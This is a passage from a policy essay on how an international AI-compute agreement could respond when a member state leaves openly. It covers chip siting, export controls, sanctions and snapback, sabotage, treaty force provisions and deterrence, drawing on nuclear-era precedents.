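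The two governments disagreed about the veto and about who would be stronger if the plan collapsed before it was complete, not about where the plants should be. The consultants had acknowledged in their chapter on the transition, also at Atomic Archive, that American plants would stay in the United States throughout, so a breakdown would leave it "in a favorable position". Fairer terms might have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, was certain decades later that Stalin would not have given it up.

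### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B are the only members of an AI agreement. Companies in A own 60% of the chips it covers, and companies in B own 40%. Some arrangements also place chips in a third country, C. B then leaves, and each country takes over the chips on its territory that it can run. The table gives every figure as a percentage of the original stock.

| Where the chips are, and what happens when B leaves | On A's soil | On B's soil | On C's soil | A can use afterwards | B can use afterwards |
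|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country hosts its own chips | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A and B swap 20, and each seizes the other's | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A and B swap 20, and the swapped chips work only for their owners | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| A and B swap 20, and B has sabotaged its chips in A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A and B swap all their chips, and each seizes the other's | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
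| C hosts 20 from each and shuts B out | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C hosts 20 from each and sides with B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| C hosts 20 from each and keeps them all | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| The agreement gives A and B equal shares | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the chips work for anyone who holds them, the outcome depends on how many chips each country has on its soil and whether it can run them, not on who owns them.

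### Each state hosts its own

In the simplest arrangement, each member keeps its chips on its own territory, where no other member can seize them. Companies keep their models and data at home and continue to use their existing data centres. If B leaves, it keeps its 40%, so the location of the hardware does not discourage it from leaving.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mostly takes this approach. Large data centres would stay where they are, and members would have 120 days to move smaller clusters into declared facilities. The siting rules are meant to help inspectors and might, for example, require every site to be reachable within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Members would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval, which would make it harder for a state to bring chips home quietly before leaving the agreement. *Mechanisms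 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, where an inspection is more likely to expose secrets.

Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips at a few large sites limits breakout, because other states can watch and disable those sites more easily than many small ones. That is true if those states are willing and able to reach the sites after the host leaves the agreement. Otherwise, consolidation helps the host, because its chips are already installed in large buildings with enough power to run them.

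### Each state hosts some of the other's

Reciprocal siting, as in Plan A, is meant to give each side something to lose. But if states A and B swap 20% of their chips and each can use what it seizes, both end up with as much computing power as they had before. B loses only the data on its chips in A, and perhaps some models.

Under the swap, B loses computing power only if it can't use the chips it seizes. If the chips work only for their owners, B drops from 40% to 20% and A from 60% to 40%. This is a good reason to combine placing chips abroad with the ability to disable them remotely, as Daniel Kokotajlo recommended for Plan A. But B would then lose half its computing power while A would lose a third, so B would probably ask for a smaller swap or some other concession.

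B could also secretly ruin its own chips in A, for example with a software update, before seizing A's chips in B. Both countries would then have 40%, erasing A's lead. To prevent this, A would need to control updates to the chips it hosts, which their owners would be reluctant to allow.

Swapping everything would be worse for A, because B would then hold the larger stock and would gain 20 points by leaving. A stronger state should therefore agree to exchange equal amounts rather than equal proportions.

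Security is the main day-to-day problem. A company would be running its models in a rival's building, on the rival's electricity, with the rival's engineers nearby. It could limit the risk by sending only older or openly published models abroad, but then it could not use those chips for its most valuable work. Distance is a smaller problem. Light in an optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Washington to Shanghai. A person waiting for a chatbot would hardly notice the delay, and it would not affect a training run inside one building, although moving very large datasets there would take time.

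### A third country hosts

Scher and colleagues mention a further option that their draft does not adopt. Members could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. In the example, C hosts 20% from each side. If C stays loyal to the agreement, B leaves with only 20%, half of what it would have had if all its hardware had stayed at home.

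But if C sides with B, B has 60%, three times as much as it would have alone. If A was six months ahead in AI when a pause began and B left a year later, the formula derived from Gan's model shows C's choice cutting B's catch-up time from 3.9 months to 2.4. C could also keep all 40% and become as strong as A. These options would give C a lot of bargaining power, even though both sides chose it because it was weak and neutral.

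Drafters could divide the chips among several countries. If four countries each hosted 10% and one of them sided with B, B would hold only 30%. But adding hosts makes it more likely that at least one will side with B. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of doing so, that likelihood would be 34%. Every additional host would also need inspectors, guards and a reliable power supply.

In 1953, when the United States was proposing an international pool of nuclear material, Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, considered where to store it. His *Atomic Control Plan* (Bowie, 1953) separated the risk of secret production from the risk that a state would seize known facilities, much as AI researchers now distinguish secret violation from open exit. To guard against seizure, he suggested keeping the stockpile somewhere hard for a likely aggressor to reach,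 so that other states could act before the aggressor converted the material into weapons. He was less concerned about a small pool, because states would still have large stockpiles of their own.

A vault of uranium can be almost anywhere, but working chips need a large power supply and a good network connection. Remote sites would therefore suit chips in reserve, such as Plan A's cold storage, better than chips in use. Aarne and Petrie describe a flexHEG setting that makes a chip refuse to run unless it is near a trusted landmark. With this setting, chips that B carried home from C would not run. If C had changed sides, though, it could leave the chips in place and let B use them over the internet, and it might also take control of the landmark.

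### Shares fixed by the agreement

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants favoured a planned balance of plants among nations. Another of their chapters, at Atomic Archive, discusses how to place plants so that no nation need fear that a neighbour's plants would give that neighbour an advantage if it "suddenly developed aggressive intentions". An AI agreement could likewise fix how much computing power each country hosts, regardless of who owns it. If the shares were equal, A and B would still have the same amount of computing power after a seizure.

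A and B would first have to agree on what the shares should be based on. A would probably suggest present holdings, and B might prefer population, the size of the economy or equal shares. If A is ahead in AI, equal shares could make A less safe, because B would leave with 50% of the hardware instead of 40%.

The real starting point is much more lopsided. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese owners have 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 6%. If those chips are all in China, raising China's share to 40% would mean moving about 7 million more there. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, they would be worth about $210 billion. A government that restricts sales of advanced chips to China is unlikely to agree to that. The parties could reach the same balance more slowly by letting China add chips while the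 United States added none, but the United States would then be worse off with each year the plan lasted, the same problem that troubled both sides in 1946.

Fixed shares would also slow both countries down. A could not open a new data centre until B was ready to match it, and a shortage of power in one country would hold back the other.

### Iran's share of a French plant

States have tried putting a sensitive plant in one country and sharing its output with others. Eurodif, a company founded in 1973, built a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France for several European countries. Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in 1975 and lent $1 billion towards construction. In return, Iran was to have the right to a tenth of the enriched uranium.

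After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its order, stopped its payments and demanded the loan back. It later asked for the uranium, but France refused to deliver it. The two governments fought over the money for more than a decade. They settled in 1991, when France agreed to repay about $1.6 billion including interest. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

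From the French point of view, the siting had worked. When Iran changed sides politically, it had no plant on its territory to seize. Its revolutionaries could claim a share of the company and eventually got money, but they could not enrich uranium at Tricastin.

Iranian officials drew a different lesson from Eurodif, which they have often cited as proof that Iran cannot rely on a foreign supplier and must enrich at home. Iran had other reasons for building its own plants, some of them in secret, so the dispute was at most one cause among several. It still illustrates a risk for a state that keeps its chips abroad, which is that the host may cut it off. A government that expects this has a reason to build a second stock of chips at home, perhaps in secret.

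### American chips in the Gulf

The closest AI equivalent to third-country siting is in the Gulf, although no treaty governs it. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that the Emirati company G42 is building and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. The companies expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use, 200 megawatts would run about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the full campus about five million.

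A Gulf government could nationalise the chips, as Saudi Arabia did with Aramco, which it took over from its American owners in stages between 1973 and 1980. Saudi Arabia paid the owners, and the company kept working closely with American firms. But AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas an oil field can produce for decades. A government that seized a data centre would give up access to the next generation of American chips, and possibly American military protection.

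This dependence makes nationalisation unlikely in ordinary times, but it would matter much less in a race that lasted only months. The host would also have other customers. G42 once had close ties to Chinese suppliers, and agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. That change moved the company towards the United States, but a third country could later realign again.

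Both governments would have some legal authority over such a site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of data centres outside the United States, explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals abroad. The United States could therefore order an American operator to refuse a customer or shut down a job in Abu Dhabi. If the host government put its own managers in charge of the site, the United States could still forbid the American company to supply software or spare parts, but it could no longer give orders to the people running it.

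Some governments hope that "data embassies" will settle the question. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the premises protection similar to an embassy's. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign states and companies run data centres there under foreign law. In an AI agreement, such a status would make seizing the hardware plainly unlawful but, like other forms of immunity, would not prevent it. The host would also still control the electricity, cooling water and cables, so it could stop the chips without entering the building.

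Physical attack on data centres became a practical concern in March 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran retaliated against targets across the Gulf. Amazon Web Services reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The company described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, and urged customers to move their work to other regions.

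The damage came from a country with no part in running the data centres. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain had seized anything or changed sides. An agreement that relied on third-country siting could therefore fail even if no host defected. In the example, destroying everything in C would leave A with 40% and B with 20%. A would have lost a third of its chips and B half, though neither had broken the rules, and B might then decide that staying in the agreement was too risky. Governments could bury or defend the sites, or choose hosts farther from likely wars, but each precaution would add to the cost. A planner who wants to be able to destroy the chips if the host defects, however, would see this vulnerability as an advantage.

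### Dividing the means of making chips

Siting chips abroad affects what a host can use immediately, but its position in the longer run depends on whether it can make more. Suppose C has sided with B, leaving B with 60% of the original stock and A with 40%. If A can still make enough chips to double its stock every year and B can make none, A overtakes B after about seven months.

This is why Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Under Article VI of their draft, a sale of AI chips from one member to another would have a presumption of approval. A sale of equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Sales of either to buyers outside the agreement would have a presumption of denial.

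They reason that chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can turn out new ones for many. They are especially worried about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry with the other members' help and then leaves. The council could also cap annual chip production, so that no member built up a stock that would shorten its breakout time. Few others have taken up the idea. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include export controls on factory equipment, and both also cap production.

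Licences alone would not show where a machine went after delivery. Aarne and Petrie suggest registering some kinds of chipmaking equipment and using random inspections to check that each machine is still in its registered factory and production line. Koopmanschap and Barten do not see secret factories as an immediate danger, because plants for the most advanced chips are too large and complex to hide. They expect this to change if dangerous models come to need much less computing power.

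A stronger version would divide the industry so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone. One might design the chips and make the memory, for instance, while another made the lithography machines and a third ran the factories. A departing state would keep its own part of the chain and lose the rest. It could reduce the effect by stockpiling memory or spare parts before it left, but it would have more trouble securing the skilled engineers who keep a foreign lithography machine working.

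This division partly exists already, but it favors the United States. The companies that dominate advanced chipmaking are in the United States or in its partners Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China depends on these companies, which need China mainly for materials such as refined rare earths. Those materials are easier to stockpile or replace than a chip factory. To restrain both countries equally, the division would need an indispensable step in China or in a country that would not automatically follow the United States.

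Taiwan would be central to any such arrangement, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the NPT either, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues think a similar agreement could cover its chip factories. Such an agreement would allow inspections, but it would not protect the factories in a war over the island, which could cut off new chips for every member at once.

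### Running a machine without being able to copy it

The uranium industry has also let countries use machines without teaching them how to build them. Urenco began with a treaty that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in 1970, and it has enrichment plants in all three countries. The three governments jointly control what happens to its centrifuge technology. When France and the United States later acquired plants with centrifuges of this type, the machines came as "black boxes". The plants can run them, but the host country does not get the designs or the right to look inside.

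A government that seized such a plant could keep enriching uranium, possibly for many years, because good centrifuges are durable, but it would struggle to replace them or build a second plant. A country that kept AI chips would be in a similar position even without any special arrangement, since owning a processor does not give it the factory or the know-how to make another. Chipmaking equipment could be treated like Urenco's centrifuges, with the supplier's engineers installing and servicing sealed machines in the host's factory. If the host left the agreement, the machines would run until they needed a part or a repair that only the supplier could provide.

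Urenco's centrifuge designs still leaked. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took them home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran, which never received its share of Eurodif's uranium, began enriching at home with centrifuges derived from Urenco's designs.

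Iran took many years to turn those designs into working plants, and copying an advanced chip factory would probably be harder, because such a factory depends on thousands of suppliers. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has a domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips. An agreement could ask China to stop expanding that industry or to open it to inspectors. If China left, it would still have the factories and the engineers who built them.

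## What can the remaining parties do, and how quickly?

After an open exit, the remaining parties can negotiate with the host, cut off its supplies, impose sanctions, resume their own AI development, sabotage the host's programme or attack its data centres. The milder responses would take months or years to affect chips the host already has. Sabotage and attack could stop a training run within days, but carry the greatest risk of war.

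### Fault, dispute or departure?

The other parties may not know at first that the host is leaving. If the recorders at one site stop transmitting, the cause might be a power cut, a dispute over inspectors' access or the start of a breakout. Article XI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for finding out. A member that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows up to ten days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours.

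The table assumes that the host has 100,000 H100s and starts a forbidden training run when the notice arrives, and that the council orders an inspection as soon as the five days end.

| Step | Time since the notice | Computation by then | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host acknowledges the notice | 36 hours | 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 |
| Host explains itself | 5 days | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 17 |
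| Inspectors enter the site | 6 days | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 |

A host could therefore meet every deadline and still exceed the limit many times over. Scher and colleagues concede that five days may be too long. The council must also order the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one at its own site.

Article VII of the same draft suggests a faster first step. If the treaty's technical body cannot be sure what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off until the body is sure. Large data centres give off a lot of heat, so other states could check from outside whether a site had shut down. An honest host would lose only some computing time by complying, so a host that kept its chips running would give the others good reason to suspect more than a technical fault.

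Recorders at a large site might fail dozens of times a day, so the rule would have to limit the response to a single failure. It might shut down one rack when one recorder stops reporting, and the whole building only when many stop at once. The operator would also need somewhere else to run essential civilian services.

### Negotiation and the way back in

Talks can begin the same day and are most promising if the host has a specific grievance, such as unequal inspections or chips it never received. But the host can keep using the hardware during talks unless it agrees to stop, and it can also use the talks to gain time. The other parties should therefore ask it to keep its large sites switched off while they talk.

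Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under Plan A, governments would handle less serious disputes with ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, export controls or exclusion from the Olympics. A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that it offers no procedure for settling disputes before the two sides destroy each other's chips. It cites the World Trade Organization as a better model, because the WTO is supposed to settle disputes by rules rather than power. That system can fail too, as the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, when the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. One of Plan A's authors replied to the critique that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals.

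A host that regrets leaving needs a way to return. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021, 30 days after filing the paperwork. Returning to an AI agreement would be harder because the host would have to account for its chips and for any models it had trained while outside. Article XV of the draft sets no terms for returning. Article XII comes closest by requiring members to stop acting against a state once they have certified that the dangerous work has ended or the state has verifiably given up its hardware.

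If the terms for rejoining were too generous, the host could gain by leaving temporarily. It could leave for a month, train a model with 10^26 FLOP and rejoin with a copy hidden on a disk. Terms that were too harsh would give it no reason to come back. One compromise would be a penalty that grows with time outside the agreement. For example, a host that reconnected its recorders within three days, with complete logs, might face no penalty, while one that stayed out longer would lose a larger share of its chips with each further week.

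### Cutting off chips, parts and software

Governments can order exporters to stop shipments within a day. They can also tell cloud companies to close the host's accounts, which would immediately end its use of rented chips abroad. MIRI would also ban imports of the host's AI services and forbid members' citizens from helping with prohibited research, even if they moved to the host country.

The chips already in the host's data centres would keep working, so a cut-off would do little to stop a first training run.

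MIRI writes that making state-of-the-art AI chips outside the agreement would be virtually impossible if China, the United States and its close allies were all members. That gives a smaller host good reason to stay. But if the United States left, the agreement would lose Nvidia and the Californian factory that makes the light sources for ASML's most advanced machines. The remaining members might then be short of chips themselves.

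A large host can also retaliate. During its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and within about two months some carmakers in other countries had to halt production. Governments planning to cut off China would need to stockpile such materials first.

### Sanctions that need no new vote

The UN Security Council took almost four years to impose sanctions on North Korea. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a faster mechanism, commonly called "snapback". The Council lifted its earlier sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the deal could complain of a serious breach by Iran. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so a veto, which normally blocks sanctions, could only help restore them.

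France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, also with four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China declared the return of the sanctions invalid and refused to apply them. Iran did not give in, and a year later its bombed nuclear sites were still closed to inspectors. The mechanism had removed the need for a new vote, but governments still had to be willing to enforce the sanctions.

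Drafters of an AI agreement would also have to specify who can start the process. The United States tried to start it in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt. The right to start the process has to last as long as the agreement does. The European governments used their right less than two months before it expired.

A thirty-day wait before sanctions would be too slow for AI, since 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in that time. The drafters could shorten the wait to a few days. Even immediate sanctions would leave the chips running, so their main value would be to deter a host from leaving and to give a host that has left a reason to return.

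Snapback could in principle apply to the United States or China. Neither could veto the return of sanctions, but each would first have to let the Council approve sanctions against it that would take effect if it left. If either did leave, other countries would have to restrict trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

### Resuming their own development

The other parties can lift their own limits and try to stay ahead. Whether they succeed depends on how quickly they can restart and how much computing power the host has. Lifting the limits would not affect the host's chips, but it would reduce any lead the host gained.

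Members also need a legal right to do this. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party's serious breach radically changes every other party's position, each of the others may suspend its own duties. The convention's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. But a state that gives proper notice and leaves has not breached the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the remaining members would also have to give notice and stay bound for another 12 months while the departed state was free.

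Naval treaties of the 1930s included an escalator clause to deal with this problem. The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had refused to join, and in 1938 it would not say whether it was building larger ones. The United States, Britain and France then used the clause to raise their common limit to 45,000 tons, and they kept the treaty until war broke out in 1939. But they had underestimated Japan, which was secretly building battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

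After a state leaves an AI agreement, the remaining members could similarly raise the FLOP limit in steps while continuing to inspect one another. That would be better than dropping every limit at once, but it would still move them towards the race they joined the agreement to avoid. A government that believed the race was likely to end in catastrophe would see little protection in taking part in it.

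### Sabotage

Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, is the best-known sabotage of a monitored programme. It destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

A cyberattack on an AI programme might corrupt a training run or disable a site's cooling. It could take effect within minutes if the attacker already had access to the host's systems, but gaining that access might take months or years. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that leading AI projects are vulnerable because most have lax security and depend on huge buildings and fragile supply chains. A host that planned its exit would try to fix its security first. It would also save copies of its model throughout the training run, so an attack that left the chips intact might delay it by only days.

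Verification devices would be the worst place to hide a means of sabotage. If a member used a recorder to attack a departed host's chips, every other host would have reason to unplug its own recorders, which could end verification among the states that had stayed.

### Article XII and the use of force

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues authorises "Protective Actions" to stop the development of superintelligence, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, under the following conditions:

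- There is credible evidence that the state is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement's rules, or is about to.
- The action is necessary and proportionate, and is a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member first tries measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- The member limits harm to civilians where practical, and does not use the action to annex territory or change a government.
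- It publishes a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, as soon as security permits.
- It stops once the threat has ended.

Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a member that misused the article.

A government could invoke the emergency exception after almost any exit. The host in the example passes the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so a government could argue that sanctions would be too slow. But that limit is only a quarter of the computation DeepSeek-R1 required. Few governments would start a war over a model of that size, and crossing the limit would not by itself show that the host was trying to build superintelligence. Members would need to agree in advance on a larger amount of computation, or a kind of research,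 that would justify force.

The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a technology that might become dangerous later. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, so an AI agreement could not override it. Under the draft, a state remains subject to protective actions after it leaves, but a departed host would be unlikely to keep its earlier promise not to retaliate.

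An attack could begin within hours if forces were ready, and it is the only response that reliably destroys chips. The treaty's records would show where the declared data centres were, but the host could move its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites may fail to detect sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A host with 100,000 could divide them among a dozen such sites if it had time before the attack.

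Bombing would also fail to eliminate a finished model, which the host could already have copied elsewhere. Forethought adds that the attackers would have to destroy the host's chip factories as well, or the host could rebuild. A campaign on that scale would be hard to present as a limited protective action.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a broader kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect major powers to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner dominance, and think this threat could discourage states from starting such projects. To make MAIM less dangerous, they recommend that states explain beforehand how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what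 happens inside them.

The basic form of MAIM needs no treaty, so it could continue after an agreement collapsed. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival finished building the dangerous AI system. This differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine its name recalls, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its AI programme loses as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and that other states could steer it away from the riskiest methods. The RAND objection is weaker for a member state, because it can use AI for permitted purposes and so would lose more from an attack on its data centres than from staying in the agreement.

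David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft containing Article XII, doubted that there would be time to act, because AI systems that improve themselves might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say this would take months to years, and that states could choose earlier warning signs. Their answer is less convincing for an agreement under which computing power has grown for a decade, because self-improvement could then be much faster.

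*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, which is harder than its designers acknowledge. An open exit makes observation harder still, because it removes inspectors and recorders just when other governments have to decide whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause premature attacks, but consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal, but it does not make a mistaken attack on a state that has left the agreement any less likely.

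### Would the host believe the threat?

Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, in Syria in 2007 and in Iran in 2025. The United States joined the attack on Iran nine days after it began. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do, and either might see an attack on its largest data centres as the start of a wider war.

Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases, and in June Ukrainian drones hit bombers deep inside Russia. Neither case led to a nuclear response. But these attacks are weak evidence that an attack on AI data centres would stay limited, because none of them was meant to deprive a nuclear power of a technology it considered decisive for its future.

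Plan A would reduce the danger by putting new data centres in third countries, where a rival could disable them without attacking the owner's homeland. Friedman objects that these exposed sites would tempt states to strike first, because in a crisis each side would fear losing its own chips. A false alarm could also tempt a state to strike first.

Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours how a threat to destroy data centres could fail even if every weapon worked. In his scenario, a new American president favours AI, companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and the United States goes ahead. Other governments are worried but think the project will probably turn out well, so they do not destroy the data centres, which would wreck their own economies. Kokotajlo thinks a deal that ended this way would still be better than no deal, because the world would have gained several years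 for safety research.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, whereas judging whether an AI project has become dangerous would be more like asking a panel of experts who often disagree. If the host leaves openly, the remaining parties know that it has stopped accepting limits, but not how dangerous its work is.

To prevent hesitation, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That might make the threat more believable, but nobody could stop an attack triggered by a faulty sensor.

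### Can the agreement survive one exit?

If a minor host leaves, the agreement can probably continue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and a state with 100,000 H100s would have about 0.5% of them. It would struggle to overtake states with far more chips and engineers. Almost every other country stayed in the NPT after North Korea announced its withdrawal. MIRI argues that an AI agreement could work without every country, provided its members controlled the chip supply and could disrupt forbidden projects.

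The greater danger from a minor host may be the example it sets. If it leaves, keeps its chips and suffers little, other members will expect the same treatment. It could also offer its data centres to companies or researchers from the remaining member states.

The departure of the United States or China would be far more serious. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, another state might catch up in a couple of years. The remaining power would therefore have months to respond if the other left, but years if most other states did. It would probably resume development or leave the agreement too.

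The draft's Executive Council initially has only two members, so if one left, the other would have sole control. Smaller states might not accept that, and they would have little power to enforce the rules against the member that had left. The draft would need a rule for adding council members before an exit.

Even if the limits collapsed, the remaining parties could keep their recorders running. They would still know what one another's chips were doing, so they might race with less panic. If the departed state later wanted to return, they would have to reconstruct only that state's missing computing records.

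### Writing the response down or leaving it open

Arms control treaties often don't specify what members will do to a state that leaves. Scher and colleagues chose to state the response explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better and a written article can also limit how members use force. But a government then has to ask its legislature to approve a treaty under which foreign states may bomb its data centres. Future threats would also be less believable if members later failed to act on the article.

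Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity about what would trigger a response. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. A host that knows exactly where the line is can work just below it. But if the line is unclear, governments are left to argue about their response after the host has started computing.

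One reason to make reversible measures automatic and leave force to a separate decision is that recorders may fail and lead members to conclude wrongly that a host has left. After such a mistake, members could resume shipments, lift sanctions and restore their own limits, but they could not undo a missile strike. The draft makes force optional, which fits this reasoning, but it also makes sanctions optional. Under Article XI, the council can call for sanctions only after it has determined that a violation occurred, and by then the host in the example could have been training for more than five days.
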